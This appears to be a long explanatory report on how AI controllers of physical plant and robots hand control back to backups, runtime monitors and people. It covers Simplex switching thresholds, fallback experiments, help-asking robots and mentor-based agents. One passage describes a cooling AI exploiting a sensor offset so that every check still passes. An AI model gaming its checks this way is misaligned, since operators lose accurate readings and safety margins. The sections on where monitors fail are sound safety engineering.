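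A long run without trouble limits how often trouble can plausibly occur. If problems arise at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), which falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*. The 840-hour test is therefore compatible with a problem every 280 hours, or about every 12 days. Four years of nearly continuous operation rule out, at the same level of confidence, anything more frequent than about once in 16 months. This is much stronger evidence, but it applies only to conditions like those in which the plant has already operated. It also provides little evidence about the fallback, because a model that runs without trouble rarely triggers it.

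### Why handing control back works here

Heating and cooling large volumes of liquid takes time. Imagine a cooling loop with 50,000 litres of water that removes 1,000 kilowatts of heat from a building. Warming that water by 1°C takes about 210,000 kilojoules. If the AI chooses poor settings that leave cooling 10% short, the water warms by a degree every 35 minutes:

210,000 kJ ÷ 100 kW = 2,100 seconds

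An older controller that takes over at the next five-minute cycle has plenty of time to correct this. The Cruise robotaxi, by contrast, started its harmful pull-over less than two seconds after hitting a pedestrian. But if the data centre's pumps or chillers stop completely, the water warms by a degree every three and a half minutes, and switching controllers won't help.

The older controller also has to be ready. In the commercial buildings, it had been running the plant the day before with the same equipment and sensors. Handing over to it is a form of degrading in which the site loses some efficiency but keeps its cooling. A false alarm therefore does little harm, so engineers can make the trigger fairly sensitive. The general theory of switching to a backup adds conditions on when the switch must happen, which are easier to meet when the process is slow.

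### When the older controller cannot help

A backup controller can become outdated while nobody uses it. Suppose a site replaces a chiller after three years of AI control. Engineers retrain the model but forget to update the rule-based backup, which then starts the machines in the wrong order when the AI fails. Luo and colleagues' trial could not reveal this problem, because it used the older controller every other day.

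Staff skill can deteriorate in the same way, which matters most at ENEOS because the fallback for the valves is a person. One adjustment every 15 minutes amounts to about 35,000 a year, and an operator who joined after 2022 may have made hardly any of them. The company has also mentioned the retirement of experienced staff as a problem. Staff said that if a new model they are developing fails, they can return to the current one. That protects against a bad update but not against a disturbance that neither model has learned to handle.

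Regular practice would reduce both problems while giving up little of the energy saving. If a site saves 10% of its energy with AI and uses the older controller for one day in 30, its saving falls by about a third of a percentage point. Practice also reveals steps that people forget to plan for. Pellerzi describes a drill in which Google refuelled a site's backup generators as if in an emergency. Staff had calculated how many tanker trucks they needed but not how long each took to empty. At 300 gallons a minute, a 7,200-gallon truck takes 24 minutes, not including the time needed to handle the hoses and get through the security gate.

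Neither controller can handle certain other anomalies. On an extremely hot day, the data centre may need more cooling than the chillers can deliver under any settings, and the remedy is to reduce the load, for instance by shutting down some servers. A power cut, a failed pump or an attacker inside the shared control system can also disable both controllers.

Sensor errors are more subtle and can make the AI perform worse than its backup. In the commercial-building trial, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F, the upper limit. This saves energy if the main sensor is right, but if it reads 2°F low, the water is really at 47°F and every check based on that sensor still passes. A controller that left the chiller at 45°F would have stayed within the limit. An alarm on the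 difference between the two sensors would catch this, as would a technician with a thermometer.

### What CISA and its partners recommend

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, two other US agencies and agencies from six other countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), recommends that any process using AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. It advises owners to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, such as a drop in performance or safety. It also advises them to add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident plans.

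The agencies state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property. They want owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. A person can't realistically approve every change, since a five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day and Google's operators had already found it too burdensome to implement changes manually. The guidance allows a more workable arrangement, in which safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors trigger human intervention.

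CISA and its partners also warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills people need when it fails. They recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other instruments or their own senses, which could reveal a bad sensor that all the software relies on. To make these checks at an unattended site, somebody would have to travel to it or the owner would have to install independent instruments. The guidance sets no schedule for practising the fallback and no numerical thresholds, so a company could technically comply with a fallback that nobody has used for years.

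The agencies' firmest warning is about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Their guidance is that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information.

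## Backup controllers and experiments on which fallback works

Google's data centres and the ENEOS plant had minutes to return to conventional control. In a faster system, the backup has to take over while it can still bring the system back within its limits, and engineers need a way to calculate how late the switch can happen.

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that has not been proved safe with a simple backup that has been proved safe. A runtime monitor checks the capable controller and can switch to the backup. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the architecture in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, according to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised.

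*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that has not been proved correct and a slow one that has. A small component, also proved correct, lets the fast program rearrange the items but not alter them, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead.

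Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the machine stable after the command. It rejects commands that might lead to instability and allows the rest, including poor ones. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. When the main controller is in use, the aircraft should stay in conditions that the second one can handle.

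The proof covers the monitor and the backup, so engineers can retrain or replace the capable controller without repeating it.

### States from which the backup can recover

A system can still be within its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no brakes can stop in time.

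*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as the permitted states from which the backup controller keeps the system in that set from then on. The set depends on the backup, so if the backup stops a vehicle by braking, better brakes would enlarge it.

Engineers often describe the set with the condition

*V*(*x*) ≤ *c*

Here *x* is a list of measurements, such as a robot's distance from its path and the error in its heading. The function *V* combines them into one number that is zero at the target and grows as the system moves away from it. Engineers choose *V* so that it always falls while the backup is in control, and choose *c* so that every state with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* is within the safety limits. If the backup takes over when *V*(*x*) ≤ *c*, *V*(*x*) can't rise above *c*, so the system stays within those limits. Similarly, a marble rolling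 in a bowl with too little energy to reach the rim stays in the bowl, because friction keeps reducing its energy.

The capable controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the case to introduce runtime monitoring. The case also shows the limits of remote advice, since the instructor understood the danger but could not fly the jet.

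### A worked example of when to switch

Suppose an equipment room must not exceed 32°C, and a mistake by its AI controller makes the temperature rise by 0.5°C a minute. The backup needs six minutes to take effect, perhaps because a spare chiller has to start. The room warms by 3°C in that time, so the monitor must switch to the backup by the time the room reaches 29°C.

More generally, the highest safe reading at which to switch is

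*L* − *r*(*d* + *t*) − *e*

where *L* is the limit, *r* is the fastest rise, *d* is the backup's delay, *t* is the time between checks, and *e* is the most by which the sensor might read low.

| Assumption | Calculation | Switch by |
|---|---|---|
| Original example, with continuous checks | 32 − 0.5 × 6 | 29°C |
| Sensor may read 1°C low | 32 − 0.5 × 6 − 1 | 28°C |
| Monitor checks every two minutes | 32 − 0.5 × 8 | 28°C |
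| Temperature rises 1°C a minute | 32 − 1 × 6 | 26°C |
| All three changes | 32 − 1 × 8 − 1 | 23°C |

A monitor set to 29°C would let the room reach 35°C if the temperature rose at 1°C a minute. The room would also reach 35°C at the original rate if the sensor read 3°C too low.

If the room normally runs at 24°C, a threshold of 23°C would leave the backup in control all the time. The owner would then need a faster backup or a better sensor to get any use from the AI. With all three changes in place, cutting the backup's delay from six minutes to three raises the threshold to 26°C.

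A monitor that also measures the current rate of rise can be less strict. With continuous checks and an accurate sensor, it can leave the AI in control as long as the temperature plus six times the rate per minute stays at or below 32°C. At 0.1°C a minute, the AI can stay in control up to 31.4°C. But this assumes the rate won't increase after the switch. If a pump fails a minute later, the room may overheat before the backup takes effect.

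### When the proof and the robot disagree

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a Simplex monitor on a wheeled robot that had to stay within a metre of its path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. The backups were two simple path-following controllers. Calculating the recoverable sets took about 100 minutes per controller and was finished before the robot moved. During operation the monitor used an average of 0.03 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control cycle.

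The researchers reversed the main controller's steering to create a fault. In a simulation based on the same equations as the proof, the monitor needed to look only one cycle ahead, or 0.05 seconds, to keep the robot within a metre in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, this look-ahead was far too short:

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation on the real robot, across backups and curves |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 5.4 to 11.4 metres |
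| 0.25 seconds | 1.3 to 2.3 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.6 to 1.1 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.4 to 0.7 metres |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. In the temperature example, this is like assuming a six-minute delay when the backup needs much longer. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system differs significantly from that model. Jäger and colleagues found by experiment which look-ahead worked, and the proof does not show that it would be enough on another surface or with a heavier load.

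They then used the monitor to supervise a neural network trained to copy a human driver, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The robot strayed no more than 0.41 metres, but there were only three runs.

The main controller gets control back automatically once *V*(*x*) falls to a set fraction of *c*. Using a fraction stops the system from switching back and forth at the boundary. Automatic return is convenient for a robot that often drifts off course, but it has the same weakness as exception mode on the mine trucks. The check covers the robot's position and heading, and would not detect a person who had walked up to it in the meantime.

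### Holding still or backing away near a battery

Simplex determines when the backup should take over but not what it should do. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares four fallbacks using the same controller and monitor rule.

In their simulation, a robot arm carried a grocery item past a battery module with two exposed terminals. The item stood in for a conductive object that could bridge the terminals and short-circuit the battery. OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, controlled the arm. The researchers counted a hazard only if the item came within 20 mm of both terminals at the same time.

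The monitor forecast the item's position three control steps ahead and rejected commands that would bring it too close. One of four fallbacks then replaced the rejected command:

- **Holding** cancelled the movement.
- **Retreat** moved the item away from the terminals, in the permitted direction that gained the most clearance.
- **Barrier projection** looked for the smallest change that would make the command acceptable.
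- **Sampled search** tried a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the original command, and took the first acceptable one.

The researchers repeated the comparison with three rejection rules, based on closeness to both terminals, closeness to either one, or a combination. They ran each setting on 192 matched episodes. The ranges below cover all three rules.

| Fallback | Tasks completed | Episodes with a hazard | Commands rejected |
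|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45% | 27% | None |
| Holding | 14–15% | 4–5% | 21–22% |
| Retreat | 43–44% | 2% | 2% |
| Barrier projection | 44–47% | 11–16% | 2% |
| Sampled search | 39–52% | 16–36% | 3–4% |

Holding cut task success by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, with no measurable gain in safety. The high rejection rate suggests that the arm gets stuck. When it holds still near the terminals, the network receives almost the same view as before, so it probably proposes much the same movement and the monitor rejects it again.

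Barrier projection and sampled search interfered least with the original command, but they caused significantly more hazards than retreat and did not complete significantly more tasks. Cao and colleagues attribute the additional hazards to the item staying close to the edge of the forbidden zone. Under one rule, sampled search led to hazards in 36% of episodes, compared with 27% with no monitor.

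The rejection rule mattered much less than the fallback. Once each rule had a suitable safety margin, all three gave nearly the same results.

Retreat also did best with a second network that carried a bowl. Without a monitor, 9.4% of its episodes had a hazard. Retreat reduced this to between 3% and 6%, while holding left it at 9.4% under the only rule the researchers tested it with. When they placed the battery module at random, holding reduced task success by 21 percentage points compared with no monitor, and retreat reduced it by five.

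The results are good evidence against "hold still" as a universal default, but they cover only a narrow kind of task. The simulator supplied the exact shapes and positions of the objects, and the researchers measured distances without modelling electricity. The arm also had somewhere to retreat to, whereas the Cruise robotaxi had a woman underneath it and no direction known to be safe. Nobody in the experiment could release a stuck arm, but a remote assistant might recover some of the tasks lost by holding still.

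### Finishing a flip, aborting it or falling safely

A humanoid robot can't hold still halfway through a flip. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave such robots a fallback ladder, which is an ordered list of responses. The robot moves to the next response when the current one is likely to fail. One neural network performs the flip, another abandons it and tries to land the robot on its feet, and a third controls the robot's fall to protect its head and hands.

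Fifty times a second, two further networks estimate the probability that finishing or aborting the flip will avoid a fall over the next second. The robot continues while the estimate for finishing is above 20%. If that estimate drops to 20% or below, the robot aborts if the estimate for aborting is above 87%, and otherwise starts a protective fall. It can't return to an earlier option during the same flip.

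The researchers tested the ladder and two shorter versions on a simulated Unitree G1 robot under random disturbances. They counted a fall whenever any part of the robot other than its feet touched the ground.

| Fallbacks available | Flips completed | Falls | Head contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Abort only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
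| Full ladder | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

The full ladder prevented most head contacts and reduced the share of completed flips by 2.5 percentage points. But it isn't clearly better than aborting every time. In 1,000 attempts, a robot that can only abort would fall about 74 times and hit its head 50 times, while one with the full ladder would fall about 261 times and hit its head 16 times. Compared with always aborting, the ladder prevents 34 head contacts but adds 187 falls. If all falls are otherwise equally damaging, this is worthwhile only if a head contact adds more than about five and a half times the damage of an ordinary fall.

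The 87% threshold probably explains much of the difference, because it makes a robot fall on purpose even when its estimated chance of landing on its feet is 80%. Ju and colleagues chose both thresholds by experiment, and limited false alarms for the flip to 1% of stable simulated runs. An owner whose robot has a cheap head and expensive joints might reasonably choose a lower threshold for aborting.

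The team also tried to replace the ladder with a single network. One trained both to flip and to limit damage still hit its head in 24% of attempts. The best of several networks trained to imitate the ladder's choices hit its head in 10%. These networks had partly learned how to fall but not when to give up the flip, which supports keeping the monitor separate from the controllers.

On a real robot, the LimX Oli, the team first triggered the fallbacks by hand during side flips. The abort brought the robot back to a standing position in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall protected the head and hands in 12 of 16. They then tested the full ladder in 18 trials, with the threshold for finishing raised to 30% so that it would hand over more often:

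| What the robot did | Achieved its goal |
|---|---|
| Finished the flip | 2 of 2 |
| Aborted | 9 of 10 |
| Aborted, then fell protectively | 3 of 4 |
| Went straight to a protective fall | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 15 of 18 |

Fifteen successes in 18 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 59% to 96%. The count is also weak evidence of whether the robot chose well, because a protective fall counts as a success even if the robot could have landed on its feet.

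### Where stopping belongs on the ladder

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) makes a safe stop the first fallback. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the robot reverses to the last position from which it had an acceptable action, then searches again with more options, and finally asks a person to take over. Stopping can come first because the design assumes that engineers have checked the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in which the robot may operate, but a robot in mid-air has no such manoeuvre.

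Asking a person is a poor last step for an unattended machine, because it may get no answer. The last step needs to work without help, like the springs that closed the valves on MCP-01.

Zhong and colleagues want developers to report how often a robot uses each step alongside its collision rate, since a robot that stays safe only by stopping constantly is not useful. Holding in the battery experiment would score poorly on that measure. The learned model used by Zhong and colleagues can rank the available actions but can't override a rejection by a fixed safety check. A language model that chose the fallback itself would need a similar restriction.

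### Commands that go stale

Freezing can also mean repeating the last command while the machine keeps moving. In *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems*, Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues (2026) studied software that estimates the relative heading of a drone and a ground vehicle from camera images. A gate accepted an estimate only if the target looked large enough in the image and recent estimates agreed with one another.

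When the gate rejected an estimate, the software either froze on the last command or blended in a little of the new estimate:

new command = (1 − *α*) × last command + *α* × new estimate

Suppose the last command was 10°, the new estimate is 14° and *α* is 0.1. The frozen command stays at 10°, while the blended one moves to 10.4°. If the gate keeps rejecting estimates for long enough, the software switches to a separate blending factor for recovery.

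The researchers used headings recorded in a laboratory and added random noise to the target's apparent size or position. The table gives the average error in the command for the strongest noise of each kind.

| Condition | No gate | Gate, freezing | Gate, blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 0.09° | 0.10° | 0.10° |
| Noise in apparent size | 0.23° | 0.35° | 0.25° |
| Noise in position | 0.75° | 3.2° | 0.50° |

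Under strong position noise, the gate accepted only 1.6% of the estimates. Their average error was 0.44°, so the gate was good at selecting estimates. The 3.2° error came from repeating old commands while the true heading changed. The repeated commands were also very smooth, so an operator judging the system by its steadiness might have thought it was working well.

Blending beat having no gate only under position noise. The researchers drew each error independently, and blending tends to average out such errors. It would not remove a constant error from a misaligned camera. The researchers also never used the commands to steer a vehicle. In real use, a wrong heading changes what the camera sees next, which could correct the error or make it worse.

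A machine that repeats its last command while it waits for remote approval has the same problem. How long it can safely wait depends on how quickly the right command changes, so its timeout should account for that as well as how fast staff usually reply.

### Monitors that share the controller's blind spots

Every monitor described here depends on sensors, a model of the machine and a working computer. If the controller shares them, a single fault can cause errors in both.

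Cao and colleagues tested this by giving the battery monitor wrong measurements while it used retreat. Under the rule that kept the item away from either terminal, independent errors of typically 20 mm in the terminals' positions raised the hazard rate from 1.6% to 9.4%. An error of typically 10 mm in the item's size raised it to 12%. The smaller error did more harm because underestimating the item's size makes it seem farther from both terminals than it is, while independent position errors can partly cancel out. A shared fault among gas detectors has the same effect.

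A monitor can also measure the wrong thing. Cao and colleagues tried one that reacted only to physical contact, but two thirds of the hazards occurred without contact. The monitor rejected 9.7% of commands, but the hazard rate did not change. In the matched episodes, 17 tasks succeeded only without the monitor, and just two succeeded only with it.

Physical damage can invalidate the recoverable set. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system responds, so a Simplex design made for the undamaged machine may no longer work. A drone with a damaged wing may need more height to pull out of a dive, but the monitor would still use the old boundary. This is a serious weakness for handling anomalies, because damage is often why the backup is needed.

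*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex guarantees safety only if the backup and the monitor both run correctly in every control cycle. An operating-system crash could disable both, along with the main controller. Sha proposed putting the backup on a separate programmable chip so that an operating-system fault could not affect it.

None of the experiments tested long periods without people. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish component tests, trials of a physical task and sustained operation. They caution that success in a physical trial does not guarantee success in sustained operation. The battery and heading studies tested components on simulated or recorded data. The wheeled robot and humanoid studies added physical trials, but these were too short for much sensor drift or wheel wear.

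## Robots that ask for help when uncertain

A runtime monitor can detect that a robot arm is about to short-circuit a battery, but it can't determine which of two bowls a person meant. For problems like this, researchers have built robots that estimate their uncertainty and ask a person when it is too high. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, one of the best-known methods. In the paper's main example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The instruction fits both, and the metal one could start a fire.

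### How KnowNo chooses between acting and asking

In KnowNo, a language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then treats the list as a multiple-choice question and gives each option a probability. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so these probabilities are unreliable. KnowNo accounts for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps enough options to include the right one at a chosen rate.

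Before the robot starts work, engineers collect *N* example situations and label the right step in each. Every example gets a calibration score:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right option

A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely. The engineers choose an error target *ε*, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score in position

*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up

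This score is the quantile, *q*. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option from those remaining or halts the operation if none is right.

With 19 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.7, KnowNo keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives three options probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the first two remain and the robot asks for help. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only the first option remains and the robot acts on it. If the model gives five options a probability of 0.2 each, none remains and the robot asks for help.

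The guarantee is that

P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − *ε*

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions when all 20 scores are sorted. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case KnowNo keeps the right option. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but with a worse model KnowNo keeps more options, so the robot asks for help more often.

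For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a right answer at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

### How strong the guarantee is

The 90% in the example is an average over all the sets of 19 cases that the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set can give a much lower rate. By the formula that Ren and colleagues use for a single calibration set, there is a 1% chance that the true rate is below about 70% with 19 cases, or below about 86% with 400. They used 400 cases and tightened the threshold until they could be 99% sure of reaching their target. Labelling the cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks.

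Lower error targets require far more data. Nineteen cases can't support a target below 5%, because *k* would be 20 and there is no 20th score. A 1% target needs at least 99 cases, and a target of one in a million needs 999,999, which would take about 3,750 hours to label at the speed Ren and colleagues report. An error target of 15% may be acceptable for a robot that tidies a kitchen, but the method is a poor fit for decisions that could kill someone.

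The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. Suppose 1% of situations are anomalies, and the robot gets every one wrong without asking. It can still meet a 10% error target as long as it errs in no more than about 9% of ordinary situations.

### The original trials

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds up the model's raw probabilities, starting with the most likely option, until the total passes a threshold. They tuned the simpler method to choose the right plan about as often as KnowNo, so that they could compare how often each asked for help. The two trials used an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences and a mobile robot that worked in an office kitchen.

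| Trial | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for choosing correct plans in both trials and needed less help than the simpler method. It still asked for help in two thirds of the kitchen tasks and nearly all the sorting tasks. The language model dates from 2023, and a current one would probably rule out more options. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's model with GPT-3.5, which was worse at the multiple-choice format, the robot asked for help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%, but the share of correct plans stayed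 at 87%.

Asking for help less often isn't always an improvement. Gao and colleagues point out in their survey of robotics that fewer interventions may cut costs, but that withholding help a robot needs can undermine safety.

### Successors that check whether the robot can do the task

In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out the right plan. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, criticise KnowNo for assuming that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses.

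Their method starts from several candidate movements. A learned model of the robot's surroundings predicts what each movement would lead to, and a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes each result in words. It then picks the description that best matches the instruction, or "none of the above". Conformal prediction again decides which answers to keep, and there are three possible outcomes:

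- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several remain, it asks a question, such as whether the person meant the left hole or the right one.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls, and later trains on the correction.

Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model's judgement. Separating the two kinds of request saves effort, since answering a question takes a person much less time than steering an arm. It would also be useful to an unattended site, because somebody with a phone can answer "left or right?", while taking over the controls requires a good link, suitable equipment and a trained operator.

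Other researchers have extended the idea to other kinds of robots. *INSIGHT* (2025) generates requests for help in models that turn images and instructions into movements, and *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building.

### Why an anomaly weakens the guarantee

KnowNo's guarantee applies only when new situations come from the same source as the calibration cases and a person answers correctly whenever the robot asks.

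An anomaly can break the first assumption, because it may be a situation the engineers never thought to include in the calibration cases. Its score is then no longer equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions. Suppose someone has stored a cleaning chemical in a drink bottle, and none of the calibration cases involved anything like this. The model gives "put the bottle in the fridge" a probability of 0.95. That is the only option above 0.3, so the robot acts without asking. Conformal prediction corrects for overconfidence that appeared in the calibration cases, but this kind did not appear in them.

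The robot may also ask for help if the strange situation happens to make the model's probabilities more even, but the guarantee no longer covers how often that will happen.

One remedy is to keep recalibrating while the robot works. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, built a robot that puts an interval around each movement it predicts and asks for help when the interval gets too wide. After each answer it adjusts the width, *w*:

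new *w* = *w* + (*γ* ÷ *p*) × (*miss* − *α*)

Here *miss* is 1 if the person's movement fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, *α* is the acceptable rate of misses, *γ* sets the size of the adjustment, and *p* is the probability of getting feedback at that step. If *α* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.01 and feedback comes at every step, a miss widens the interval by 0.009 and a hit narrows it by 0.001. If feedback comes only a tenth of the time, both adjustments are ten times larger, to make up for the steps without feedback.

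This method worked well when the situation changed. A person trained a robot arm to wipe a line in a straight path, then switched to a zigzag. The robot became more uncertain, asked more questions than one using an older method, and learned the new movement faster. In a separate test on share prices, where the software received the true price only 10% of the time, well-chosen settings kept the miss rate close to the target.

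The bound on the error gets weaker as feedback gets rarer. If the errors lie between 0 and 1 and *γ* and *p* stay constant, the miss rate over *T* steps is provably within 1/(*γT*) + 1/(*pT*) of the target. Over 1,000 steps, with *γ* = 0.01, the bound is 11 percentage points when feedback comes a tenth of the time and 20 points when it comes a hundredth of the time. At a thousandth, the bound exceeds 100 points and is useless. With no feedback at all, the interval never changes, so this fix for the first broken assumption makes the robot more dependent on the second.

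Feedback in this work is also "intermittent" only in the sense that people don't comment on every movement. In the published algorithm, the robot gets an expert's answer in the same step whenever it asks.

### What silence does to the kitchen robot

The original trials allow a rough estimate of how the robot would have performed with no person present. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of the kitchen tasks and acted without asking in the other 33%. If nobody had answered and the robot had stopped each time it asked, it would have acted on the right plan in 20% to 33% of the tasks and on a wrong one in at most 13%.

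If the robot had acted on its highest-ranked option instead of stopping, it would have behaved exactly like the robot that never asks, which chose a wrong plan in 38% of the tasks. The robot's default when nobody answers therefore matters more than the choice between KnowNo and the simpler method, which changed how often it asked by only 14 percentage points.

If people picked the wrong option in 5% of replies, the kitchen robot's share of correct plans would fall by up to about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues list the need for faithful answers as a limitation and suggest modelling human error in future work. The calibration also treats each robot separately, so it does not account for a shared cause that makes hundreds of machines ask for help at the same time, as happened to Waymo in the blackout.

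### Pessimism and mentors

Another line of research starts from irreversible harm. A driverless car, for example, can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. Most learning theory assumes instead that a machine can make up for any mistake later, so it can learn by trying everything. A machine that isn't allowed to try dangerous actions has to learn about them in some other way, such as by asking a mentor (a person or a policy known to be safe).

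Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers many possible models of how the world works and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. It takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction *β* of its belief. Call this group *M*. The agent then looks for the plan with the best worst case:

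maximise over plans *π*: the minimum over models *ν* in *M* of *V*(*π*, *ν*)

*V*(*π*, *ν*) is the reward that the agent expects from plan *π* if model *ν* is true.

For example, the agent might give one model a probability of 97% and another 3%. Opening a valve earns 0.9 under the first model but nothing under the second, where it floods the site. Leaving the valve half open earns 0.6 under the first and 0.5 under the second. With *β* = 0.95, the first model's probability exceeds the threshold, so the agent considers only that model and opens the valve. With *β* = 0.99, the agent considers both models and prefers the half-open valve, because its worst case is 0.5 instead of zero.

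An agent that judges plans by their worst case would rarely try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it better actions. At each step, it samples one plausible model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs. If the mentor's expected reward under these models exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor whenever every available plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

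Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true behaviour, and that real rewards never fall to zero. They do not assume that situations repeat. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking shrinks to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody told it which events to avoid, provided the event is simple enough for one of the agent's models to describe.

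Being "sufficiently pessimistic" can require a *β* very close to 1. In the proof, the chance of breaking the rule for a given event is at most (1 − *β*) divided by the starting probability of a model in which that event ends all reward. If that starting probability is one in a million, keeping this bound to 1% requires a *β* of 0.99999999. The agent would then have to consider an enormous number of unlikely models, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is intractable except in very simple cases. There is also no bound on how long the agent takes to become self-sufficient.

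A mentor's absence would be most harmful when every plan has a worst case of zero. All plans then tie, and the mathematics allows the agent to break ties arbitrarily, so without an answer from the mentor it could do anything.

### Avoiding catastrophe with fewer and fewer questions

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, dropped the models of the world and relied on similarity. At each of *T* steps, the agent meets a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The aim is to make the agent nearly as safe as the mentor over the whole run, so that this gap approaches zero as *T* grows:

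*R* = (*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₜ) − (*a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₜ), with *t* = *T*

Here *m* is the probability that the mentor's action avoids catastrophe at a given step, and *a* is the same for the agent's action. Small risks matter because these probabilities multiply across steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

The key assumption is that what the mentor advised in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. In a later paper, the group gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer.

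Even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, the first result is negative. If the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help at a rate falling towards zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action. An answer in one section doesn't help in another, so the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up over a long run.

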